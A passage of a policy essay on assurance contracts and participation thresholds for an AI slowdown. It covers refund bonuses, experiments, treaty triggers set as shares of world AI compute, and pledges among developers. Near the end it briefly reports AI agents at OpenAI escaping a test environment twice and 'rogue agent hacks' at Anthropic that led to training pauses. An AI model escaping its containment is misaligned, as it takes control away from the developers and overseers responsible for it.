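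That leaves an outside funder, and Li, Liu and Swallow (2017), in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*, suggest charities, researchers or government agencies with enough money and credibility. They compare a bonus fund to the matching grants that philanthropists already offer. For AI companies the fund would have to be much larger, since a bonus of a few million dollars would be tiny compared with the revenue from a new model. The sponsor would also need to set the money aside in advance, because otherwise the bonus would be another promise the companies could doubt.

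Offering a bonus can persuade people that a project will succeed, because offering one for a project likely to fail is expensive. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, tested this with entrepreneurs who knew whether their projects were good and investors who did not. Entrepreneurs offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with bonuses more than three times as often as those without. If a well-informed government offered a large bonus for an AI agreement, developers might reasonably conclude that the government expected their rivals to sign.

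A bonus also attracts parties that want the money more than the restraint. Suppose a party values joint restraint at only 2, so that a successful contract would leave it 3 worse off. Without a bonus, it has no reason to sign. With a bonus of 1, it may sign in the hope that someone else will refuse. It gains 1 if the contract fails and loses 3 if it succeeds, so it can expect to gain by signing if the chance of success is below a quarter. A signature is therefore weaker evidence that the signer wants restraint when the contract offers a bonus.

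The sponsor could make this bet riskier by keeping the number of signatures secret until the deadline, though sincere parties might then find it harder to encourage each other. The threat of losing 3 also works only if a company that signs would have to honor the contract. Breaking the contract saves a company up to 5, so if inspectors would catch half of all breaches, its deposit would have to be more than 10 to deter it.

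Even parties that like the agreement may prefer that it fail if the bonus is too generous. With a bonus of 4, four signers would collect 16 from a failed contract, whereas success is worth a total of 15 to the five parties. The four could pay the fifth party 3.2 to refuse and keep 3.2 each, leaving all five better off than under the agreement.

A similar limit applies when the sponsor divides a fixed pool of money in proportion to what people offered, as Zubrickas (2014) proposed in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) restates a theorem that if the pool is larger than the project's net value, this version has no stable outcome in which each person chooses a definite contribution. When the total just reaches the target, at least one person would do better by giving slightly less and collecting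 a bonus. When the total falls short, someone would do better by offering slightly more and getting a larger share of the pool.

### Small stakes in the laboratory

Evidence on refunds without a bonus is mixed. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) cite several laboratory studies in which a promised refund raised contributions, and one in which it helped more when the threshold was relatively high. But *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) found that in an experiment people played only once, thresholds imposed from outside were "ineffective at best and often counterproductive", whatever the refund rate. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that almost all groups reached their threshold and that refunds made only a small difference. Players in that experiment also got some return from contributions that fell short of the threshold,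 so giving was less risky even without a refund.

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reported the first laboratory test of refund bonuses. Participants each made one decision, all at the same time, and the experimenters varied the bonus size, the group size and what participants knew about each other. Participants responded to the bonus in the predicted direction but deviated systematically from the theory, under which the project always succeeds if the bonus pool is not too large. Li and colleagues interpret the results as showing no significant improvement over a plain refund, except in some special settings and periods.

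The later experiment in Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, produced clearer results. Groups of ten students at Purdue University had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth between 20 and 100 experimental dollars to each student, who knew only their own value. Students could contribute as often as they liked and saw every contribution as it arrived. If the group missed the target, everyone got their money back. In some campaigns they also got a bonus of 20 per cent, either on all their contributions or only on those made in the first minute.

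| Bonus | Campaigns that reached the target | Success rate | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% at any time | 133 of 220 | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% in the first minute | 154 of 230 | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly, but the difference between them could be due to chance. When the bonus was available throughout, students tended to wait. The typical campaign took 110 of its 120 seconds to reach the point where one person would have gained by paying the whole remainder, which left little time for anyone to do so. The early bonus brought that point forward to 58 seconds. It also cost less, averaging about 13 experimental dollars per campaign instead of 21. If the sponsor's target was 10 per cent above its actual costs, the early bonus slightly more than paid for itself, while the other bonus left the sponsor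 worse off than if it had offered no bonus.

Every project in the experiment was worth much more than it cost, yet about a third failed even under the best arrangement. The stakes were also tiny. In real money, each group was trying to raise $6, and the typical bonus after a failure was about 11 cents per person. Students earned an average of $26.25, including $5 for turning up. When a project succeeded, participants lost only what they had chosen to pay, so the experiment can't show how a bonus would affect parties that wanted the agreement to fail.

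A newer experiment gave people a stronger reason to refuse. Its players owned separate assets that a buyer wanted to combine, such as adjoining plots of land. The purchase went ahead only if enough owners agreed to sell, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. Tabarrok reported in *Breaking Ground* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that groups with a bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without one in the second half of the sessions. This setup is closer to the case in which four of five signatures suffice, and the result suggests that a bonus may work better against holdouts than it did in the five-party example, where the gain was modest.

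Tabarrok concludes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses "work!" He invented them and co-wrote several of the main experiments, but Li and colleagues also found in their own laboratory that a bonus made success more likely.

Their field trial was less encouraging. They wrote to 2,000 households in Rhode Island, asking for money to delay the harvest on a ten-acre hayfield where bobolinks, a declining songbird, were nesting. Some letters promised that if the appeal failed, anyone who had pledged a minimum amount would get a refund plus $20 or $40. Only 66 people gave, and the bonus did not clearly raise the number of donors. The $40 bonus seemed to lower the average donor's gift by about $32, perhaps because people gave just enough to qualify. There were too few donors to learn much about the best size for a bonus. The offer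 also puzzled people, some of whom told the researchers they had not expected a charity to pay them if its project failed. Company lawyers would understand the offer more easily, but they might be just as suspicious of the motive.

### Twenty thousand promises to move house

The Free State Project began in 2001, when Jason Sorens, then a graduate student at Yale, proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to one small American state and change its politics. Signers declared their "solemn intent" to move within five years of the 20,000th signature. In 2003 they chose New Hampshire by vote. By the time the project reached its threshold in February 2016, nearly 2,000 people had already moved.

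By May 2022, more than a year after the five years had ended, about 6,200 people had moved. Even if all of them had signed, more than two-thirds of the signers had not moved. They had paid no deposit, no court would have made them move, and nobody else's move depended on theirs once the count was complete. They had the assurance they had asked for, but moving still meant finding a new job and leaving friends behind. By 2016 some of the signatures were also more than ten years old, and people's lives had changed.

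The project still got several thousand people to move, which is a lot for a promise that nobody could enforce. But its count measured how many people liked the idea, and the organisers could have learned more about who would move from 5,000 signatures with a $1,000 deposit each. If AI companies signed an agreement without a deposit, their signatures would be similarly weak evidence that they would comply, and each company would also gain an advantage by continuing its work while the others stopped.

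### A compact that waits for 270 votes

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact has more legal force, because each state joins by passing a law. The United States elects its president through 538 electors, and most states award all of theirs to the candidate who wins the state. Members of the compact have agreed to award theirs to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, but only once they have a majority of 270 electors between them. Maryland joined first, in 2007. By the 2024 election, 17 states and the District of Columbia had joined, with 209 electors, 61 short of the threshold.

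The condition does well on most of the earlier tests. It specifies who must act and how, and anyone can check whether it has been met by adding up the electors. No state has a veto, since even California has only 54. A threshold also suits this problem unusually well. With fewer than 270 electors, the members could not guarantee the result, and a state that switched alone might give its electors to a candidate its own voters had rejected. Once the members have 270, the winner of the national popular vote becomes president whatever the other states do.

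But the compact has no deadline, and its main obstacle is that many states don't want it. Every state that had joined by 2024 voted for the Democratic candidate in each presidential election from 2008 onwards. Most Republican legislators have concluded that the present system serves them better, and assurance that other states will join does not change that. A bonus for joining a failed compact might attract a few more signatures, but only from legislators who expected it to fail.

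A member state may withdraw, but if it does so in the last six months of a president's term, its withdrawal takes effect only after the next president has qualified. This prevents a state from waiting for the election result and then leaving to help the losing candidate. An agreement among AI companies would need a similar notice period, since a company would be most tempted to leave when it was close to a breakthrough.

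### Matching the lowest offer

The contracts described so far are all or nothing. David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed a more flexible arrangement in *Price carbon — I will if you will*, published in *Nature* shortly before the 2015 Paris climate conference. They argued that countries should negotiate a "common commitment", a single rule that applies to all of them, instead of each choosing its own target. In its simplest form, each country says how much it will do if the others do the same, and the agreement then binds all of them to the lowest offer.

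Suppose each of the five parties can offer any level of restraint from 0 to 100 per cent, and costs and benefits change in proportion. A party that set its own level, as under the Paris Agreement, would choose 0, because full restraint would cost it 5 and bring it only 1.6, a fifth of the joint benefit of 8. Under the common commitment, raising the lowest offer raises everyone's restraint, so each party compares the cost of 5 with the full benefit of 8. A party that wants full restraint can safely offer 100 per cent, because it never has to do more than the least willing party offers.

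A contract that holds every party to the lowest offer helps when one party would accept some restraint but not the whole package. If four parties offer 100 per cent and the fifth offers 40, all five hold back by 40 per cent and the first four get 1.2 each. Under an all-or-nothing contract that needed five signatures, the fifth would have refused and everyone would have got 0. But a party that would rather race can offer 0, and then nobody holds back. The others would have to either leave it out, which brings back the question of how many parties are enough, or pay it to offer more. MacKay and his co-authors recommended payments from rich countries to poor ones for this reason.

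They chose a carbon price as the common commitment because one number can apply to every country, whereas emissions caps need a separate negotiation for each. AI developers would need something equally simple, such as a minimum interval between major training runs. Even then, the same interval might not require an equal sacrifice from every company. A uniform slowdown tends to keep companies in the same order, so the leader could offer a long interval with little effect on its position, while the companies behind it would give up time they needed to catch up.

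## A trigger set as a share of the world's AI compute

An AI agreement could use a share threshold like those of the Montreal, Kyoto and Paris treaties, but measure compute instead of consumption or emissions. Its duties would begin for all members once they together held at least a share *q* of the world's AI compute. This participation threshold is separate from any limit on the size of a training run, which would be one of those duties.

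### Who has a veto

A party has a veto if all the others together cannot reach *q*. If its share is *s*, the others have 1 − *s*, so it has a veto whenever *s* is greater than 1 − *q*. Suppose the United States has 70 per cent of the world's compute, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries, acting as one, have 15 per cent.

| Threshold | Who must join | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | Any one of the three | Nobody |
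| Above 15%, up to 30% | The United States, or China and the others together | Nobody |
| Above 30%, up to 70% | The United States | The United States |
| Above 70%, up to 85% | The United States and either China or the others | The United States |
| Above 85% | All three | Each of the three |

With these shares, a threshold of half the world's compute is met if the United States joins and can't be met otherwise. An American promise to slow down once an agreement's members held half of the world's compute would therefore have no real condition, because the United States would meet it by joining. A threshold of 90 per cent would make the promise depend on China joining. A Chinese government that wanted to wait for the United States could set its threshold at 50 per cent. A share can therefore make a promise depend on a rival that the text never mentions, much as the OECD tax convention's 600-point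 threshold makes the convention depend on the United States.

In reality the other countries would decide separately. If ten of them each held 1.5 per cent of the world's AI compute, none would have a veto unless the threshold was above 98.5 per cent, while China would still have one at any threshold above 85 per cent.

### How much compute each country has

*Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, gives more recent estimates of these shares, based on customs records. Of the AI compute that chipmakers have supplied since 2022, 72 per cent ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including the chips China makes itself) and about 18 per cent everywhere else. On these figures, the United States could veto any trigger set above 28 per cent, and China could veto any set above about 90 per cent.

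Most ways of counting put the American share of the world's AI compute between 70 and 75 per cent, but China's share depends heavily on the method.

| What the count covers | China's share | China has a veto above |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that Chinese companies own, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | About 95% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 6.5% to 13% | 87% to 93.5% |
| Compute that ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% | 90% |
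| Chinese companies' chips, by the power they draw | About 11% | 89% |
| Performance of large computing clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% | 85% |
| Number of AI chips in China | 18% | 82% |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimated with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled through 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit.) Adding the middle estimate of 660,000 would bring China's share to about 8 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide.

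The higher figures for China are partly due to its weaker chips. American export controls limit what Chinese data centres can buy, so many of their chips are weaker models, and China has a larger share of the world's chips than of its computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the October estimates, puts China's share of chips at 18 per cent. Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same work, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets 11 per cent by converting the ownership data into gigawatts.

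With a threshold of 86 per cent, China could block an agreement that counted chips or measured the performance of large clusters, but not one that used any of the other four methods. Negotiators arguing about how to count chips might really be arguing about whether China gets a veto.

A single threshold cannot specify every coalition. Suppose the drafters want the agreement to start exactly when the United States and China have both joined. To make China necessary, the threshold has to be above 90 per cent, but the two countries together have only 82. Any threshold that requires China therefore also requires several other countries. With the cluster figures, which give the United States about 75 per cent and China 15, a threshold between 85 and 90 would work. It would be simpler and more honest to name the two countries in the agreement.

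### Leaving out the promiser's own compute

A government could keep its own compute from helping to meet its condition by counting only the compute in other countries. An American promise would then depend on the 28 per cent of the world's compute outside the United States. China has 10 of those 28 points, or 36 per cent of the compute counted, and other countries have the remaining 64 per cent. China's participation would therefore be necessary only if the threshold were above 64 per cent. A Chinese promise would depend on the 90 per cent of the world's compute outside China. The United States has four-fifths of that, so its participation would be necessary for any threshold above 20 per cent.

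Counting only foreign compute makes it clearer whom each government is waiting for, but it also makes errors in the estimates matter more. On the cluster figures, China has 15 of the 25 percentage points outside the United States, or 60 per cent of foreign compute, compared with 36 per cent on the other estimate. Switching to the cluster figures lowers the threshold above which China has a veto from 90 to 85 per cent when the count covers the whole world, and from 64 to 40 per cent when it covers only foreign compute. An American promise with a threshold of 60 per cent of foreign compute would therefore need China on the cluster figures but not on the other estimate.

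Even if each party leaves its own compute out of the count, two parties that have made conditional promises can still each wait for the other to begin restraint. The trigger would therefore still have to count signatures on one agreement rather than restraint already under way.

### Counting companies

If the parties were companies, the United States would still have its veto in practice. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company, so no company could have blocked a threshold of 75 per cent or lower by itself. But Epoch AI found that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The American government could therefore block any threshold above 29 per cent by forbidding all five to join.

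Counting compute by owner also gives the most weight to companies that may not be training the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, so they would have almost no weight. Oracle, which mainly rents its chips out to others, would count for about 5 per cent. An agreement to slow training should probably count chips toward the company that uses them, because that company decides what to train.

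Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much AI compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last two columns of this table are calculated as if the agreement counted only these five.

| Developer | Compute in use, thousands of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five | Veto above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 | 28% | 72% |
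| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 | 26% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 | 19% | 81% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606 to 1,638 | 16% | 84% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551 to 700 | 10% | 90% |

With a threshold of 70 per cent, Google DeepMind could have a veto, even though the middle estimates give nobody one. DeepMind's range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. If DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its range and the others' figures were right, it would have 36 per cent and could block the agreement. A threshold of 60 per cent would leave a safer margin. Drafters who want to avoid vetoes should work out the shares at both ends of each range.

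A rental contract can also give a company a veto. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Applying that deal to the December figures would raise Anthropic's share of the five from 19 to 24 per cent and cut SpaceXAI's from 10 to 5. Anthropic could then block an 80 per cent threshold, which it couldn't do before.

A trigger set as a share of all the world's AI compute would not work well for these companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The five developers' 6.1 million would be between 38 and 51 per cent of that, so even if all five signed, they could not reach a threshold of 60 per cent. Much of the rest has little to do with frontier models. Meta, for example, uses a large part of its compute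 to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. A threshold for developers therefore needs a narrower total, such as the compute that frontier developers use, and a rule for deciding which companies count as frontier developers.

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. A trigger that counted all compute would give more weight to a company with many customers than to a rival that trained equally large models for fewer people. Counting only training compute would be closer to the purpose of the agreement, but a company can quickly reassign chips from one use to the other, and outsiders would find the split harder to check than the total.

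### Ships and flags of convenience

Shipping treaties use similar thresholds, based on tonnage instead of compute. Ships take on sea water for balance and later pump it out in distant ports, along with the organisms living in it. In 2004, governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention to stop invasive species from spreading this way. The convention would take effect a year after at least 30 states, together holding at least 35 per cent of the world merchant fleet's tonnage, had joined.

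The Ballast Water Management Convention did not enter into force until September 2017. Tonnage was the obstacle, since the 52 states that had joined by the time Finland completed the threshold in September 2016 had only 35.14 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage between them. Finland, with well under 1 per cent, was pivotal because of when it joined, and it never had a veto. The previous winter, the total had come so close to the required 35 per cent that the IMO had to recount the fleet to find out whether the threshold had been met, and it had not. Compute grows far faster than the merchant fleet, so it would more often be unclear whether an AI agreement close to its threshold had met it.

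The IMO counted each ship towards the country where it was registered, regardless of who owned it. Many owners register their ships under "flags of convenience", in countries with low taxes and light rules. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register around 40 per cent of the world's tonnage, so their signatures counted for far more than those of Greece or Japan, whose companies own much larger fleets. Panama had about 18 per cent, more than half of the tonnage required, but joined only in October 2016, a month after Finland. If it had joined when the 30th state did, the convention would probably have taken effect several years earlier.

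An AI chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second, and rented by a developer from a third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can reach it through the cloud. Moving a data centre is much harder than re-registering a ship, but a company can sign a new lease or set up a foreign subsidiary within weeks. If a threshold counted chips by location, a country with cheap electricity and few AI researchers could gain a large say over other countries' developers, as Panama did over other countries' ships.

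Flags of convenience weaken ballast rules less than one might expect, because members apply the rules to every ship that enters their ports, including ships registered in countries outside the convention. A developer can train a model without sending anything through another country's port, so an AI agreement would depend more on having the right members from the start.

A later shipping treaty, the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, set thresholds for both shipping and recycling capacity. Governments adopted it in 2009, but to take effect it needed 15 states with 40 per cent of the world's tonnage, and those states also needed enough scrapyards to recycle 3 per cent of their own tonnage in a year. Liberia, with its huge ship register, and Bangladesh, with its scrapyards, joined on the same day in June 2023, and the convention took effect two years later. An AI agreement could similarly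 require members that make chips as well as members that use them. That would give the agreement control over future supply, but it could also give the few places that make advanced chips a veto.

### Agreeing on the numbers

The drafters would have to decide whether to count all chips or only new ones. The United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何, compared with 72 per cent of the total since 2022. The two measures would not stay far apart for long, because the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, leaving about two-thirds of it less than a year old at the end of the year. A count of new chips would reflect changes such as tighter export controls sooner, but a count of the stock would better indicate what a country could train at short notice.

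The size of the world's stock of AI compute is uncertain. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but installing them takes weeks or months, so only 12 to 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million. The same OpenAI holdings at that time could be 9 per cent of the chips sold or as much as 15 per cent of those running.

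The gap between chips sold and chips running can also be politically awkward. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. On the usual conversion, that is roughly as much compute as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Anyone counting chips by location would have to decide whether Hong Kong is part of China for this purpose, and a count of running chips would leave these chips out altogether.

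The trigger also needs a date for measuring each party's share. Kyoto used emissions from 1990, so no country could gain a veto by polluting more during the negotiations. An old baseline would be of little use for compute, since one from the end of 2024 would miss most of the chips that existed a year later. But if the figures are updated continually, a party can gain a veto by buying more chips. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic starting with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute and growing a third faster than the total. Their combined share would pass 30 per cent in less than a year and a half, enough to block a 70 per cent threshold together, and reach about 40 per cent in two and a half years.

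A compromise would be to publish a table of shares every year and fix it for the following twelve months, so that governments and companies know whose signatures would be enough. Nobody could then change the result by placing a large chip order in the final week.

Converting other chips into H100 equivalents is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by the number of 8-bit operations they can theoretically perform per second, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100. If a chip can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit figure instead. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, has a draft treaty that defines the unit differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so operations on longer numbers count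 for more. A chip that performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and no 8-bit ones would count as half an H100 under Epoch AI's method and as a whole one under the draft treaty's. The choice of definition would therefore matter to a country with many such chips.

Both methods measure peak arithmetic, but chips also need memory and fast connections to each other. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on an index that includes those features, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An agreement about training would need a different index, and every chip producer would want one that suited its position.

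Hidden chips can make a threshold trip too early. Suppose the world appears to have 100 units of compute, China has 10, and everyone else joins an agreement with a threshold of 88 per cent. The members appear to have 90 per cent, so their duties begin. If China also had 5 hidden units, the members' true share would be 90 out of 105, or under 86 per cent, and they would have begun to slow down while facing a stronger rival than the agreement allowed for. A developer that wanted to be indispensable might instead report more compute than it had.

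Monitoring only the biggest sites would not show whether the trigger had been met. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 60 or so large data centres Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026 held about 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. Most of the rest isn't secret, but someone would have to find and count it. Smuggling makes that harder, though regulators could use technical methods to confirm where a chip is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) says American policymakers increasingly see these methods as a way to detect smuggled chips.

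Somebody has to certify that the required share has been reached. Epoch AI works from company accounts, customs records, analysts' estimates and press reports, which is enough for research but might not satisfy a government about to restrain its own industry. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its computing capacity over time. The few chipmakers know much more. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, so an inspector with access to its records could check most of the world total without relying on the buyers. Huawei's chips would need a separate count, and China might also object to a total that came mainly from American and Taiwanese companies.

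The organisers of an AI agreement could fix a list of countries' compute shares before anyone signs, as the organisers of the Paris Agreement did with emissions. They could fill gaps with estimates that stand unless a country objects, as the organisers of the Montreal Protocol did. The list would be wrong in places, but all parties could add up the members' shares and get the same total. If the agreement instead used the best estimate available when the threshold was checked, it would need a rule for cases where the estimated range included the threshold, such as a range of 72 to 80 per cent with a threshold of 75.

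Even a perfect count of chips would become a poorer guide to danger over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a country with 10 per cent of the world's compute could, after a little over three years, train a model that would once have needed all of it. A 90 per cent threshold that leaves out no serious competitor in the first year may therefore leave one out by the fourth. Drafters can raise the required share later or limit how long the first commitment lasts.

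*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. On the latest figures, the two countries together would have 82 per cent of the world's compute. That coalition might be enough for a one-year slowdown but useless for the halt of possibly several decades that Scher and colleagues want.

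### How AI treaties and drafts begin

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. No single country has a veto, and five countries with hardly any AI chips could bring it into force. This low threshold suits a convention meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A country can protect its own citizens' rights whether or not others do the same, so it loses little if its rivals stay out. It would be reckless to use the same threshold in an agreement to stop large training runs, because countries that stopped could fall behind rivals that stayed out.

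Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, propose an agreement centred on the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of its governing council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition including both countries could bring in nearly all the others by offering access to AI infrastructure and imposing sanctions on those that needed more persuasion.

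This resembles the way the Paris Agreement gathered speed after China and the United States joined together, but the duties here are far heavier. It also means accepting that each country has a veto, because on Scher and colleagues' estimates neither could safely carry out the full halt without the other.

The draft on the book's website has a similar ban on large training runs but spreads power more widely. Its council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which would also hold permanent seats here, and ten elected members. Compute plays no part in allocating seats, so Britain, which has a very small share of the world's AI supercomputers, would have the same vote as the United States. A government could reasonably accept equal votes on a council and still insist that no country's duties begin until the countries with most of the chips have joined.

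The draft also shows a timing problem with compute thresholds. Members would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find their large groups of chips and move them to sites that inspectors could monitor. An official inventory would therefore exist only once the treaty was in force, but a compute threshold needs one beforehand. The solution is to make reporting one of the light duties that begin at signature, and to estimate the chips of countries that haven't signed. The reporting rule would need to be precise. An earlier proposal for a treaty with a compute cap asked states to declare "large concentrations of advanced hardware" but did not define "large".

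Two nuclear agreements could take effect only if certain important countries joined, and they identified those countries by name rather than by any measurement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so none of the five could block it alone.

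The agency's formula would work well for companies. An agreement could require four of the five developers in the table above, whatever their exact shares, provided that any four would be willing to proceed without the fifth. The formula works less well for countries, because only two have large shares and no other country could replace either. A clause might instead name the United States and China and require that countries with at least half of the remaining compute also join by a stated date. On the latest figures, that means 9 of the remaining 18 percentage points. The clause would give vetoes to the two named countries and probably to no others, and errors in the estimates would affect only the smaller part of the condition. For a modest slowdown that could start without China, the drafters could omit China's name and keep the rest of the clause.

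### Talks that could carry a threshold

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would use the chair to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China, the two most important parties, both belong to the G20 and so would be part of the talks. But Burnham's list does not include a slowdown, and a threshold could not determine when the compact takes effect, because a statement of principles has no starting date.

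The G20 normally works by consensus, which gives every member a veto over the wording. A compact acceptable to all members might still invite willing ones to sign a separate annex with firmer duties, which would take effect once enough of them had joined. The compact's disclosure provisions might be more useful in the short term. If members agreed to report their AI compute by a common method, later negotiators would at least have figures to work from. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 could be asked to estimate the compute of countries outside the G20.

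A hotline between the American and Chinese governments for AI emergencies would need no participation threshold, since it would start when both sides connected it. They could use it to warn each other about an accident or ask about a suspicious event, and neither would have to slow down. It could also carry routine information. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, linked directly to each other, and later used them to exchange the notifications their arms treaties required. The United States and China could use an AI hotline to exchange yearly figures for their computing capacity, starting with the largest data centres, which are the hardest to hide.

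## Pledges among AI companies and their employees

The five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates could slow down together without a treaty by signing an assurance contract. They haven't done so, although all five have signed a much weaker document. Competition law is one obstacle, because it treats a joint promise by rivals to slow down far more harshly than the same promise by one company.

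### What a contract between developers would contain

The table shows one possible contract. Pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, uses a large share of the chips.

| Term | Possible version |
|---|---|
| Signatories | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI |
| Restrained activity | Starting a pretraining run above a stated size |
| Threshold | Any four of the five |
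| Deadline | 60 days after the contract opens for signature |
| Count-keeper | An audit firm that holds the signed copies and the deposits |
| Length | Six months, renewable only by signing again |

The restrained activity is the hardest of these to define. If the contract bans new training runs from 1 July, a company can start one on 30 June and train through the slowdown, so the ban should cover every run that begins after the contract opens for signature. A six-month ban would also barely delay a company that has just finished a large run, but it would delay a rival with its chips installed and its data ready by almost the full six months. A minimum gap between runs, counted from each company's last start, would be fairer. With a gap of nine months, a company that last started a run in January could start another in October, and one that started in May would wait until February.

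The contract's length depends on how close the companies outside it are to the signers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead over China is six months, a six-month halt uses all of it, and working at half speed for six months uses three months of it. A short contract also limits the damage if the signers have misjudged the lead, but with six-month contracts they would have to reach the threshold again twice a year.

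A threshold of four out of five companies is sensible only if any four would stop training while the fifth continued. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, might each refuse to stop while the other keeps training. The contract could then require both of them and any two of the other three, which would give each of them, but no other company, a veto.

### What the companies have instead

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed the scheme described earlier, in which all developers pause work on similar models when one developer's model fails a safety test. They offered four versions: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, all hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any model failed its tests, or be required by law to test and pause.

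Besides pausing training, developers would hold back similar models from release, restrict access to those already on sale and stop publishing related research. A company whose model had passed every test could lose revenue because a rival's had failed. Alaga and Schuett wanted such pauses to be rare, but they left open the two questions that companies would be most likely to dispute: how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, and how similar another model must be to fall under it.

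In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the first half of this scheme without having agreed to it. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke out of a test environment. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In late September, Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) appeared alongside a headline about a second escape and a second pause at OpenAI. Each company was reacting to its own models. Under the 2023 scheme, the companies that had no incident would have paused too.

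Some company safety policies mention competitors, but mostly as a reason to relax the company's own requirements. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. This reverses the logic of a conditional pledge, because one company's failure to adopt safeguards can loosen another's commitments.

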